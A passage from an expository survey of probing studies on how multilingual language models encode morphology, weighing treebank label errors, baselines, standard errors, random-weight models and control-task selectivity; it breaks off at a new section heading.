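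The rule for names has also changed. Zeldes and Schneider (2023), in *Are UD Treebanks Getting More Consistent?*, compared successive releases of the two largest English treebanks. *Glowing* in the place name "the Glowing Sea" was tagged as a proper noun up to version 2.7 and has been tagged as a verb since version 2.8. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used version 2.1 and Acs and colleagues used version 2.9, so an English word like this could have a different part of speech in the two studies' data.

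Zeldes and Schneider also measured how well the two treebanks agree. They trained a parser, a program that finds each word's head and its relation to that head, on each treebank and tested it on both. On the first treebank's test set in version 2.11, the parser trained on that treebank was right on 90.9 percent of the words, and the parser trained on the second was right on 84.3 percent. The gap was wider in version 2.6, at 90.2 and 81.8 percent. Some of the remaining gap comes from differences in the kinds of text, and the scores measure syntax rather than morphological features. But these are two of the most actively maintained treebanks in UD, so merging treebanks, as Acs and colleagues do, probably adds at least as much inconsistency in languages that get less attention.

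McCarthy and colleagues found errors in the annotated features. One Spanish treebank labelled the singular verb *vas* ("you go") as feminine and plural because its ending is common in feminine plural nouns. Spanish verbs like this have no gender. They also found that Portuguese and Spanish treebanks treat the adjective *refrescante* ("refreshing"), which has one form for both genders, differently. In the same phrase, the Portuguese annotation marks it as masculine to match its noun, and the Spanish annotation gives it no gender. A gender task would include the Portuguese word and leave out the Spanish one.

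Neither study gives an error rate for morphological features, so the effect of labeling errors on probing scores can only be estimated. If 3 percent of the test labels were wrong at random, a perfect probe would score about 97 percent. This would matter mainly when comparing very accurate probes. Systematic errors are worse, because a probe can learn them. If a treebank labels verbs like *vas* as plural because of their ending, a probe that relies on the same ending will predict the same wrong label and be scored as correct. Annotation programs tend to make systematic errors, which is a reason for caution with the automatically annotated Hungarian data.

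UD's coverage also limits what a broad comparison can show. Serikov and colleagues started with 289 UD repositories and could use 194. Of the rest, 71 had no data files, 16 had no morphological annotation, and others had a nonstandard format or only one value per feature. Almost half of the 104 remaining languages are Indo-European. They found that mBERT did best on features that are widespread in European languages and worst on features specific to a few languages, such as Hebrew verb classes. They suggest that the model is biased toward European grammar. That may well be true, but these less widespread features also tend to have fewer examples and less consistent annotation. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

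### When 65 percent is no better than guessing

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues give an example of how misleading an accuracy figure can be without a baseline. Their probe scored slightly over 65 percent on Latin, averaged over all features, and the average majority baseline was also 65 percent. Their counts of the words in the Latin test set show where the baseline comes from:

| Feature | Commonest value | Words with that value | All words | Baseline |
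|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Singular | 4,883 | 6,640 | 74% |
| Case | Accusative | 1,813 | 4,842 | 37% |
| Gender | Masculine | 1,150 | 2,296 | 50% |
| Person | Third | 1,232 | 1,556 | 79% |
| Tense | Present | 1,224 | 2,271 | 54% |
| Mood | Indicative | 1,431 | 1,701 | 84% |
| Aspect | Perfective | 814 | 1,060 | 77% |
| Average | | | | 65% |

The baseline is this high partly because there is no limit on class imbalance here. Indicative verbs outnumber subjunctive ones by more than five to one, and second-person verbs are missing because they had too few word types.

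Acs and colleagues report a similar figure, 70 percent, for their mBERT probe on case in Latin adjectives, one of their hardest tasks. If the task has five cases, the 3:1 limit keeps the baseline at or below 3/7, or 43 percent, so the probe beat it by at least 27 points. In the other experiment, by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, the probe scored almost no higher than its baseline. They used mBERT as well, so their result is not evidence that its vectors lack information about Latin. More likely causes in that experiment are the small Latin treebank, the type of probe, or the use of the last layer alone.

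### What repeated runs cannot fix

Averaging runs with different random seeds hardly reduces the standard error of 2.1 points for 200 test items and 90 percent accuracy. For an average of *R* runs on the same items, it is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200} + \frac{\sigma^2}{R}}$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation between runs. If *σ* is one point, a single run has a standard error of 2.3 points, and ten runs bring it down to 2.1. A thousand runs would leave it at 2.1. To get it down to one point, the researcher would need about 900 test items, and many languages could not supply that many for every task.

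Serikov and colleagues ran each classifier five times and averaged the results, partly to reduce the risk of a high score caused by a small test set. But a test set of 20 items has a standard error of 6.7 points at 90 percent accuracy, no matter how many times the classifier runs.

Comparisons need even more care. The difference between two tasks with 200 items each has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of five. When two models take the same test, the error is usually smaller, since the same items tend to be hard for both. In an invented case, two probes disagree on 20 of the 200 items, and one of them is right on 13 of these and the other on 7. Their accuracies differ by 3 points, but the standard error of the difference is

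$$\frac{\sqrt{20}}{200} \approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 points, so the lead could still be luck.

If the 247 tasks were independent and each task's accuracy had a standard error of 2.1 points, the standard error of their average would be only about 0.13 points. The true figure is somewhat higher because tasks in the same language share sentences. XLM-RoBERTa averages 91.8 percent overall and mBERT 90.4, and a difference that large is unlikely to come from the choice of test items. But when Acs and colleagues compared the two models separately for each combination of part of speech and feature, XLM-RoBERTa was significantly better in only five of the fourteen.

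## The view that high accuracy shows morphology learned in pre-training

Acs and colleagues use their 247 tasks to argue that mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa learned morphology during pre-training, the long first stage in which the models fill gaps in raw text. A small probe trained on the models' vectors labels about nine in ten test words correctly. Another network of about the same size, which learns only from the 2,000 training items, makes at least 50% more errors. The probe and its training data therefore can't account for the whole score, and Acs and colleagues conclude that some of the models' morphological knowledge "must already be present in the pre-trained weights".

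Few people would dispute that high accuracy shows a model learned some morphology in pre-training. How much it learned is harder to judge, because the estimate depends on the probe's design and on how well a network can do without pre-training.

### The probe and its input

The probe takes one vector from each level of the model: the embedding layer, which holds a subword's starting vector before any context has come in, and the twelve layers above it. It combines these thirteen vectors into one,

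$$h = \sum_{i=0}^{12} w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the vector from layer *i* and the weights $w_i$ are positive and add up to 1. The probe learns the weights during its own training, so it could in principle rely on a single layer. It hardly uses that freedom. In no task is the largest weight more than 2.24 times the smallest, which makes *h* close to a plain average.

The combined vector goes into a hidden layer of 50 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in *h*, adds a constant, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. An output layer turns the 50 outputs into one score for each value of the feature. The hidden layer has 768 × 50 weights and 50 constants, or 38,450 adjustable numbers. The output layer adds 102 for a task with two values and 918 for the eighteen Hungarian cases, so the whole probe has about 40,000.

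For words split into several subwords, the probe nearly always uses the last one's vector. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (Ács, Kádár and Kornai, 2021) compared nine ways of getting a single vector per word on 14 morphological tasks. For Finnish noun case, a probe on mBERT's sixth layer was right 33.0 percent of the time with the first subword and 90.7 percent with the last. For gender in Czech adjectives, the figures were 41.5 and 77.1 percent. Finnish and Czech inflect words at the end, so the last subword usually includes the ending, while the first may contain only the start of the stem. The study also used a small network to weight the subwords, and the last one received the most weight in over 80 percent of words.

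The accuracy gap between the first and last subwords is widest in the lowest layers, where probing the last subword gave eight times the accuracy of probing the first for Finnish noun case. The gap narrows in higher layers, presumably because each layer adds more information from the last subword to the first subword's representation.

The exception is Arabic noun case, where the first subword did slightly better than the last, with 76.5 against 73.3 percent for mBERT. Modern Arabic often drops its case endings, and Ács, Kádár and Kornai suggest that the first subword helps because it is next to the preceding word, which may be a preposition that determines the case. They had no data for a language that inflects mainly with prefixes, as Swahili does, so the last subword may not have the advantage in every language.

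### The networks without masked language modeling

The main baseline is a character LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a sequence one step at a time. It processes the whole sentence letter by letter in both directions, and its output at the first or last letter of the target word goes into a classifier like the probe's, with 50 hidden units. All its weights start out random, and it is trained only on the 2,000 training items. Acs and colleagues chose it because it can use context, because LSTMs are good at the related, harder task of producing inflected forms, and because it is close to the probe in size. It did substantially worse when they gave it the models' subwords instead of letters.

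The other baseline is fastText, a set of static word vectors built from the character sequences inside each word. It was pre-trained, though less than the language models were.

Averaged over the 247 tasks, the mBERT probe is right 90.4 percent of the time, the XLM-RoBERTa probe 91.8, the character LSTM 85.0 and fastText 83.3. The differences look small next to the scores, so it helps to compare errors. The LSTM gets 15.0 percent of the items wrong and the mBERT probe 9.6, a reduction of

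$$\frac{15.0 - 9.6}{15.0} = 0.36$$

or a little over a third, which is the figure Acs and colleagues give in their conclusion. For XLM-RoBERTa the reduction is 45 percent. The LSTM beats one or both of the pre-trained models on only 8 of the 247 tasks, and never by much.

Acs and colleagues treat the LSTM's score as a practical estimate of the best score achievable with the probing data alone. But the LSTM is one network with one set of design choices, and a better one might learn more from the same 2,000 sentences. The reduction of a third is therefore more likely to overstate the benefit of pre-training over such a network than to understate it.

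A comparison with Stanza, the ready-made tagger, supports the view better. Stanza was trained on full UD treebanks, which for some languages contain hundreds of times as many labeled words as a probing task. It averages 91.4 percent on the 241 tasks it can do. The XLM-RoBERTa probe reaches about the same level with 2,000 labeled words, so pre-training on raw text seems to have replaced a great deal of grammatical annotation. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, which only has to choose among the values in its task, while Stanza has to produce a complete analysis of every word and is marked wrong if it omits the feature.

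### Where pre-training helps

The advantage over the character LSTM varies a lot between features and parts of speech:

| Task | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa | Character LSTM | Errors removed by mBERT | Errors removed by XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case, adjectives | 87.6 | 90.5 | 77.9 | 44% | 57% |
| Case, nouns | 88.8 | 91.4 | 78.9 | 47% | 59% |
| Case, proper nouns | 87.5 | 89.3 | 78.8 | 41% | 50% |
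| Case, verbs | 88.5 | 90.9 | 80.3 | 42% | 54% |
| Gender, adjectives | 87.6 | 86.3 | 83.4 | 25% | 17% |
| Gender, nouns | 87.2 | 88.6 | 78.9 | 39% | 46% |
| Gender, proper nouns | 75.6 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 32% | 34% |
| Gender, verbs | 88.0 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 2% | 6% |
| Number, adjectives | 96.4 | 97.1 | 91.7 | 57% | 65% |
| Number, nouns | 93.5 | 95.1 | 88.9 | 41% | 56% |
| Number, proper nouns | 89.2 | 90.1 | 81.2 | 43% | 47% |
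| Number, verbs | 95.8 | 97.0 | 95.1 | 14% | 39% |
| Tense, verbs | 91.7 | 94.1 | 90.7 | 11% | 37% |

Each row averages over the languages that have the task. Because the rows cover different languages, their accuracies are not directly comparable, but accuracies within a row can be compared fairly.

The mBERT probe is right on 95.8 percent of items for number in verbs, one of its best results, but an LSTM trained only on 2,000 sentences is right on 95.1 percent. Verbs mostly carry their number and tense in their endings, and a network that reads letters can learn those quickly. On the one remaining task, tense in Estonian adjectives, the LSTM scores 100 percent and mBERT 98. A very high score on such a task is weak evidence that mBERT learned anything in pre-training, because a network can learn the task without it.

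Pre-training helps most with case, and with number outside verbs. The gains are particularly large for case and gender in Slavic languages. These languages have three genders, six to eight cases and a lot of syncretism, which Acs and colleagues think is too much for the LSTM to learn from 2,000 items. mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa were pre-trained on large amounts of text in each of these languages. They may also have benefited from training on at least ten Slavic languages.

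### The hardest tasks

Averaged over the two models, these ten tasks had the lowest accuracy:

| Task | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa | Character LSTM | Stanza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic proper nouns, gender | 58.4 | 64.7 | 53.7 | 59.2 |
| German proper nouns, case | 66.6 | 68.8 | 64.6 | 71.5 |
| Icelandic adjectives, gender | 67.5 | 70.4 | 64.7 | 82.1 |
| Arabic adjectives, case | 65.8 | 72.2 | 64.2 | 81.6 |
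| German proper nouns, gender | 70.4 | 69.1 | 53.5 | 78.6 |
| Albanian nouns, case | 69.0 | 71.8 | 67.8 | – |
| Latin adjectives, case | 69.7 | 71.8 | 63.0 | 81.0 |
| Irish nouns, gender | 71.2 | 72.4 | 69.5 | 80.0 |
| Dutch proper nouns, gender | 70.2 | 74.8 | 62.9 | 65.0 |
| Hindi proper nouns, gender | 70.4 | 75.2 | 60.9 | 68.0 |

Case in German proper nouns is difficult to predict partly because German marks case mainly on the article, which is ambiguous. *Der* is nominative before *Mann* ("man") but dative or genitive before *Frau* ("woman"), so identifying the case from the article requires knowing the noun's gender. A name such as *Anna* often has no article. Ordinary German nouns are difficult for the same reason, with accuracy of 72.9 percent for mBERT and 80.7 percent for XLM-RoBERTa. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026), a study of German articles in language models, makes the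 general point that how well a probe recovers a feature depends on how directly and unambiguously the words show it.

Arabic adjectives usually follow their noun and agree with it in case. But the elative, the form used for "bigger" or "biggest", does not agree, and when an adjective comes before its noun, the noun is genitive and the adjective is not. Acs and colleagues suggest that these rules may be too much to learn from relatively few examples. Ordinary Arabic spelling also omits the short vowels that express most case endings, so the written word often doesn't show its case.

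They do not explain the low accuracy on Icelandic proper nouns. The majority baseline for a task with three genders can be as high as 60 percent, so mBERT's 58.4 percent may be no better than guessing the most common gender. Stanza does about as badly on the Icelandic names and worse than both probes on Dutch and Hindi names, which again suggests that the problem lies in the names and their labels.

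That explanation does not work for the adjectives and the Irish nouns. Stanza scores 11 to 16 points above mBERT on Icelandic, Arabic and Latin adjectives and 9 points above it on Irish nouns, so these labels can be predicted from text more accurately than the probe predicted them. The high average hides these gaps, which arise either because mBERT's vectors lack the information or because 2,000 items were too few for a small probe to find it.

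### Changing the probe, the layer and the training

Critics of probing argue that a score may depend more on the probe and the data than on the model. Acs and colleagues ran several checks in response.

They replaced the standard probe with two linear ones, one of which has no hidden layer, and with two larger networks. Averaged over the 247 tasks, every variant came within 0.25 points of the original. The probe's nonlinear step therefore adds almost nothing on average, and a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector is enough to recover the labels. But a linear probe with 768 inputs can still memorize arbitrary labels for several hundred words, so this comparison does not show how much of the score comes from fitting the training items.

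The main result also held when the probe used one layer at a time, so it does not depend on mixing layers. No single layer did better than the weighted sum, but the upper layers came close. Joining all thirteen vectors end to end did slightly better than the weighted sum but required a probe more than ten times as large.

The embedding layer's results are a bigger problem for the view. Probes on this layer scored about 80 percent for mBERT and 82.2 percent for XLM-RoBERTa, even though each vector depends only on the subword and its position in the sentence. For *talossa* ("in the house"), split into *talo* and *ssa*, the probe would receive the vector for *ssa* and have no access to the rest of the word or the other words. The later layers, which combine information from the whole sentence, add about ten points. Still, the embedding layer scores below the character LSTM's 85.0 percent, so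 mBERT's lead over the LSTM must come from the later layers.

Acs and colleagues then tried fine-tuning, which means training the model itself along with the probe. This raises the number of adjustable weights from 40,000 to over 170 million and takes about 80 times as long, but it did not improve accuracy. The fine-tuned mBERT reached 89.2 percent with the better of two training procedures, compared with 89.9 for the frozen model under the same procedure and 90.4 under the standard one. With the worse procedure, the fine-tuned model reached only 76.2 percent. So the frozen vectors already provide about as much morphological information as training on 2,000 labeled items can bring out, at least with these methods. Acs and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try every trick for fine-tuning BERT. And because the fine-tuned model starts from the same pre-trained weights, the experiment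 can't separate what it learned in pre-training from what it learned from the labels.

With only 100 training sentences, the probes were still considerably more accurate than the majority baseline. A probe can't learn much of a language's morphology from 100 labeled words, so the vectors must make the labels easy to find. But accuracy kept improving as the training set grew, so mBERT's 90.4 percent depends partly on the 2,000 labeled words used to train the probe.

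### Models with random weights

The strongest check of this view uses models that have not been pre-trained. Acs and colleagues set all the weights of mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa to random values, froze them, and trained the usual probe on the resulting vectors. In another version, they kept the trained embedding layer and randomized only the twelve layers above it.

| What the probe is trained on | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
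|---|---|---|
| The normal trained model | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| Trained embeddings with random layers above | 73.5 | 74.7 |
| A model with only random weights | 67.0 | 70.1 |
| Nothing (always the commonest label) | 41.0 | 41.0 |

Pre-training lowers mBERT's error rate from 33.0 to 9.6 percent, a reduction of 71 percent. This difference is evidence that the architecture and the probe could not produce mBERT's high accuracy by themselves.

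The other comparison in the table gives this view less support. Trained mBERT scores 49 points above the majority baseline, and mBERT with random weights scores 26 points above it. A network with no pre-training therefore achieves more than half of the improvement over the baseline.

A probe can predict grammar from an untrained model's random vectors because each subword starts with the same vector every time it occurs. If *talossa* ("in the house") is in the training set, *autossa* ("in the car") is in the test set, and the tokenizer splits both before *ssa*, the probe can learn that the vector for *ssa* goes with the inessive case and then label *autossa* correctly. The probe has learned this fact about Finnish from the probing data, and the model has supplied little more than a consistent vector for each word ending.

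Acs and colleagues attribute the result to word identity. Hiding or shuffling the neighboring words changed the random models' accuracy by less than one point, which suggests that their probes got almost no information from context. But whole-word identity can't be the full explanation, because no target word occurs in both the training and test sets. The probes more likely relied on pieces that different words share, which are easy to use when the last subword is chosen for probing.

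The random models also help explain why XLM-RoBERTa scores 1.4 points higher than mBERT after training. The two models have the same number of layers and the same vector size, so with random weights they differ mainly in how they split words. XLM-RoBERTa still scores 3.1 points higher in that condition. Its larger vocabulary seems to produce more informative pieces, which could account for its entire lead after training. Acs and colleagues likewise attribute its advantage to its vocabulary and embeddings, and doubt that the difference in training text explains it.

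They decided against using random models as a baseline on the grounds that such models rely on word identity. For showing that pre-training adds something, the decision matters little, since the character LSTM is a much harder baseline to beat. But the random models show how accurate a probe can be just by matching endings to labels, and a probe on a trained model could do the same. A trained model may also give the probe better ways to label the same words, so the random models' 67 percent can't simply be treated as part of the trained model's 90. Still, the 67 percent means that a high score alone is weak evidence that the model has anything like a grammatical category.

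Results from partly trained models can also be read in two ways. Li and Subramani probed copies of Pythia and OLMo 2, two models trained to predict the next word, saved at different stages of pre-training. Accuracy on inflection was already high in the earliest copies and improved only slightly after that. The models may learn inflection very quickly, or a probe may need little help from pre-training to predict it.

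### Encoders since XLM-RoBERTa

mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa are old models by now. More recent multilingual encoders, the general name for models that read a text in both directions and output vectors, include EuroBERT and mmBERT. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *EuroBERT*, report results in areas such as mathematics and coding, and Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *mmBERT*, on standard tests of sentence classification. Nobody seems to have published a treebank-based morphological probe of either model. Whether the 2023 results carry over to them is a matter of extrapolation from other evidence.

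*Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (Dang, Raviv and Galke, 2024), the closest follow-up, reuses 43 of the 247 tasks, in 17 languages. It probes mT5 and ByT5, which are slightly newer than XLM-RoBERTa and learn by filling in longer stretches of missing text. Both models were trained on the same data, but mT5 splits text into subwords and ByT5 reads it byte by byte, which for English means letter by letter. Their average accuracy was almost the same, at 82.6 percent for mT5 and 82.9 percent for ByT5. FastText scored 77.5 percent.

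mT5's lead of five points over fastText is similar to mBERT's lead of seven, but the results varied widely by language and feature. On Basque, mT5 was right 91.7 percent of the time and fastText 52.6 percent. On French, mT5 was right 71.9 percent of the time and fastText 93.0 percent, and on Russian mT5 was 18 points behind. mT5 was far ahead on case (71.5 against 55.5 percent) and slightly behind on gender and tense.

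Dang and colleagues suggest that context makes morphology harder to access in French and Russian. That seems doubtful for Russian, since mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa made some of their largest gains in Slavic languages. The mT5 probes used only the last layer, and in many languages accuracy had peaked in the middle layers, but it fell too little after the peak to explain 18 points. The cause remains unclear. The result does at least show that pre-training on a huge multilingual collection does not guarantee vectors that beat static ones on morphology.

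DeBERTa V3, from 2021, is the only encoder among Li and Subramani's 25 models that is newer than XLM-RoBERTa. They tested their encoders only in English, which is an easy test because English has little inflection. A linear probe's accuracy on inflection stayed between roughly 90 and 100 percent at all depths.

Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026) ran a different kind of experiment in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*. They took about 100 word pairs for each of ten inflectional relations, such as singular and plural, and gave the models each word by itself. For each relation, they looked for a linear map that sends the joined vectors of every related pair to zero and keeps those of all unrelated pairs away from zero. The maps made no errors on any of the inflectional relations for ModernBERT (an English encoder from late 2024),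 RoBERTa, or GloVe (a set of static vectors from 2014).

A map that works on the same pairs it was fitted to is very weak evidence of learned morphology. Because the relations are one-to-one and each vector has at least 300 numbers, a map that fits 100 pairs can generally be found even if the vectors are random. A stricter test would be to fit the map on some pairs and test it on others.

*Lost in Translation?* (2026) compares how well frozen models predict the gender of nouns in Occitan, a Romance language of southern France. The classifier receives only the Occitan word, its Latin ancestor and the Latin word's gender. It was right 73.4 percent of the time with mBERT's vectors and 58.3 percent with fastText's. mBERT also did better than fastText in the 247 tasks, but here the words had no surrounding sentence, so its advantage must come from what it computes from the words themselves.

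The available scores for the newest encoders come from fine-tuned taggers. In *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian*, Znotins (2026) fine-tuned a range of models on the Latvian UD treebank of about 19,000 sentences. mBERT predicted morphological features correctly for 95.8 percent of words, the base version of XLM-RoBERTa and mmBERT for 96.7 percent each, and a new model trained only on Latvian for 97.7 percent.

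These numbers are not comparable with probing accuracy. Fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights, so the result depends on what the model learned from the treebank as well as from raw text. The test also covers every word in running text, including frequent words that the tagger saw many times in training, and punctuation marks, which have no morphological features. Latvian was one of the harder languages in Dang and colleagues' probes of mT5, at 77.1 percent, whereas even the weakest encoder scores above 95 percent in the tagging test. Znotins notes that the best models are close to the limit of what the tagging tests can measure, and attributes this to the size and quality of the treebank. With so much good labeled data, encoders that learned very different things from raw text can get nearly the same score.

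## The view that accuracy must be compared with what a probe can memorize

A probe learns from labeled words, so some of its correct answers may come mostly from those labels rather than from the model. This clearly happens to some extent, since a probe reached 67 percent on the 247 tasks even when mBERT's weights were random. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, argued that if a vector preserves everything about its input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. They therefore proposed measuring how much a probe can memorize and comparing its accuracy with that.

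### Training a probe on random labels

Suppose the real task is to predict a word's part of speech from a list of 45 tags. To build the control task, the researcher assigns one random tag to each word type in the vocabulary, drawing common tags more often. *Cat* might get "past-tense verb". The researcher then relabels the corpus so that every occurrence of *cat*, in both training and test sentences, has that tag. Finally, the researcher trains a new probe of the same design on the same vectors, using the random tags, and tests it.

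Nothing in English connects *cat* with its random tag. To get it right other than by luck, the probe must have seen *cat* in training, recognize it again from its vector, and remember the tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the difference between the two results:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tried this on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs, using about 40,000 training sentences of English news.

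| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, through a ten-number bottleneck | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All five probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but they differ by almost 30 points on the random tags. The large probes gain only a tenth of a point over the linear one on the real tags and memorize far more, so their extra accuracy is poor evidence of information in ELMo. Even the linear probe gets 71 percent of the random tags right, which is a lot for a method that researchers chose for its simplicity.

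Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Training on fewer sentences also made the part-of-speech probes more selective. Dropout, which randomly sets some of a network's values to zero during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

The large and small probes also made different mistakes. The large one, with 1,000 hidden units, was better at telling adjectives from nouns, but it often labeled *Systems* in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name when the treebank tags it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect, but did not test, that this probe combines two separate cues, a plural-looking ending and being a name, into a tag. If so, a large probe for number or case could also assemble a value that the model doesn't represent.

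Selectivity also depends on how hard the control task is. Hewitt and Liang built a control for a syntactic task, finding each word's head. In the control version, each word type always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. On ELMo, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 percent on the real task and 93.0 on the control, so its selectivity was negative. Finding a head is harder than remembering one of three rules for each word, so the negative score doesn't show that ELMo lacks syntactic information. For the same reason, selectivity scores from different tasks can't be compared directly.

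### Untrained encoders and smaller training sets

A year earlier, Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, had found signs of memorization with a different method. They trained LSTMs on several tasks, including language modeling and translation, and compared them with untrained LSTMs with random weights. They then trained a classifier with 1,000 hidden units to predict English parts of speech from each network's vectors, and repeated this with 10 percent and 1 percent of the labeled sentences. The table gives results for the first layer above the word embeddings, along with a baseline that assigns each word its most frequent tag in the training data.

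| Labeled sentences used | Most frequent tag per word | Untrained LSTM | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.7 |
| 10 percent | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.0 |
| 1 percent | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

Pre-training seems to add only three points when the classifier is trained on all the labels, but it adds twenty when the classifier is trained on 1 percent of them, and the untrained network then falls below the baseline. Evidently, the tags are easy to find in the trained model's vectors, while a classifier on the untrained network needs many examples to learn them.

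Zhang and Bowman suspected that the classifier was memorizing which tags went with which combinations of neighboring words. To check, they trained classifiers to identify a nearby word from a vector. Classifiers did better with vectors from the untrained LSTMs than with vectors from any trained one. The trained models' higher tagging accuracy therefore can't come from easier access to the neighboring words, which is good evidence that they learned something about grammar.

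The 247 morphological tasks already use small training sets. Each has 2,000 labeled words, while one percent of the news corpus is about 400 sentences, or very roughly 10,000 labeled words. The results for random mBERT suggest that a probe can still learn frequent endings from 2,000 words, so a small training set is not a complete safeguard against memorization.

### Selectivity across layers and models

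Accuracy alone can mislead about where a model stores grammar. Researchers had repeatedly found ELMo's first layer slightly better than its second for parts of speech, and Hewitt and Liang's linear probe gave the same result, with 97.2 percent accuracy on the first layer and 96.6 on the second. But selectivity was 26.0 points on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. Words are harder to identify from the second layer's vectors, so a probe there is less able to memorize a tag for each word, yet it still gets almost all the tags right.

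Hewitt and Liang also ran ELMo's basic word vectors through an untrained LSTM. The linear probe scored 96.3 percent on the output, only slightly below its score on ELMo's second layer. On random tags, however, the probe scored about 76 percent with the untrained network and 65 percent with ELMo's second layer.

Li and Subramani measured selectivity for morphology on a larger scale. They tested 25 models, from BERT (110 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 (8 billion), on labeled sentences from UD treebanks of English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. One probe predicts a word's inflection, which in English is one of eight categories such as plural, past or comparative. Another predicts its lemma, so *walk* and *walked* have the same label. Both probes receive the vector of the word's last subword. The control tasks assign a random label to each word form.

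Selectivity for inflection was mostly between 40 and 60 points, in all six languages. These are the results of the linear probes on the smaller BERT, with the control accuracy worked out from the other two figures:

| Depth in BERT | Inflection | Control | Selectivity | Lemma | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | 93.4 | 58.6 | 34.8 | 85.8 | 76.4 | 9.4 |
| One quarter | 97.1 | 48.5 | 48.6 | 77.3 | 64.1 | 13.2 |
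| Halfway | 97.7 | 42.1 | 55.6 | 66.5 | 53.1 | 13.4 |
| Three quarters | 96.6 | 37.0 | 59.6 | 56.4 | 45.0 | 11.4 |
| Last layer | 95.1 | 34.2 | 60.9 | 50.7 | 40.6 | 10.1 |

Selectivity for inflection nearly doubles between the embedding layer and the last layer, but accuracy barely changes. Almost the entire rise comes from the control task, where accuracy falls because individual words become harder to recognize in later layers. The last layer therefore doesn't contain more inflection than the embedding layer. The table supports only the narrower claim that a probe's 95 percent accuracy at the last layer depends less on memorized words than its 93 percent at the embedding layer.

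Low selectivity doesn't show that a property is missing. At Llama's embedding layer, the linear probe identified inflection with 91.2 percent accuracy but a selectivity of only 4.1 points. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, the figures were 94.2 percent and 1.7 points. Vectors in these models have 4,096 numbers, compared with 768 in the smaller BERT, so a linear probe has over five times as many weights to memorize with. When a probe can memorize nearly everything, its accuracy on the real task is little evidence for or against the property. A quarter of the way up Llama's layers, selectivity was already 51.6 points.

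Li and Subramani also tried a probe with a hidden layer of 64 units. Halfway through the layers of the smaller BERT, it was slightly more accurate on inflection than the linear probe (98.3 against 97.7 percent) but less selective (41.6 against 55.6 points). They found the same pattern for inflection in most of the other models, and Hewitt and Liang had found a similar one with ELMo.

In their results on partly trained models, accuracy was high from the start, but selectivity rose quickly over the first few saved copies and then leveled off. So early training changed the vectors, though part of the change may again be that words became harder to recognize.

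*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (Aduah and Meyer, 2025) used a control task when probing masked language models for part of speech in six languages. The models included XLM-RoBERTa and versions of it adapted to African languages. In every language except Igbo, whose language family is rare in the models' training data, selectivity was positive at every layer, starting low and peaking in the deeper layers. The adapted models were generally more selective than the original XLM-RoBERTa, so selectivity varies with how much of a language a model has learned, at least for parts of speech.

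### Why word identity scores near zero

Li and Subramani describe selectivity for lemmas as close to zero. They conclude that the high accuracy in early layers mostly reflects surface correlations, and that models keep information about inflection while losing information about the word's identity. They add that the lemma task is much harder in one respect, because it has thousands of possible answers while inflection has fewer than ten.

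A bigger difficulty is that the lemma task closely resembles its control task, in which each word form has one arbitrary label. The form also mostly determines the lemma, and no rule of grammar connects the form *cat* with one class number out of thousands. The Chinese data has 11,237 word forms and 11,184 lemmas, so almost every form has its own lemma, and predicting the lemma there is almost the same as predicting a random label for each form. Selectivity has to be near zero even if the vectors identify every word perfectly, and with linear probes it was never more than 0.3 points from zero.

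The two tasks differ only where several forms share a lemma. Having seen *walk* in training may then help the probe with *walked*, whereas their random labels are unrelated. If this is what selectivity measures here, it should be higher in languages with more forms per lemma. Li and Subramani's counts make it possible to check, using the linear probe halfway through Qwen2.5-7B, a model they tested in all six languages:

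| Language | Lemmas | Word forms | Forms per lemma | Lemma selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 11,184 | 11,237 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| German | 24,140 | 31,890 | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| English | 7,848 | 11,720 | 1.5 | 12.1 |
| French | 13,804 | 24,485 | 1.8 | 14.5 |
| Russian | 20,943 | 59,830 | 2.9 | 21.8 |
| Turkish | 3,776 | 11,680 | 3.1 | 0.3 |

Five of the six languages fit the expected pattern exactly, and selectivity in Russian is 22 points, well above zero. Turkish doesn't fit the pattern. It has by far the smallest dataset, and the probe with a hidden layer had a selectivity of 12.8 points there, so the linear probe may be part of the reason. Six languages and one model can't prove the explanation, but the Chinese result follows from the arithmetic alone. Near-zero selectivity for lemmas is therefore not evidence that the vectors lack information about word identity.

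Lemma accuracy falls from 86 to 51 percent in the smaller BERT, which is better evidence that word identity becomes harder to read in later layers. Control accuracy falls too, as it should if both tasks depend on recognizing the word.

### When the split already blocks memorized words

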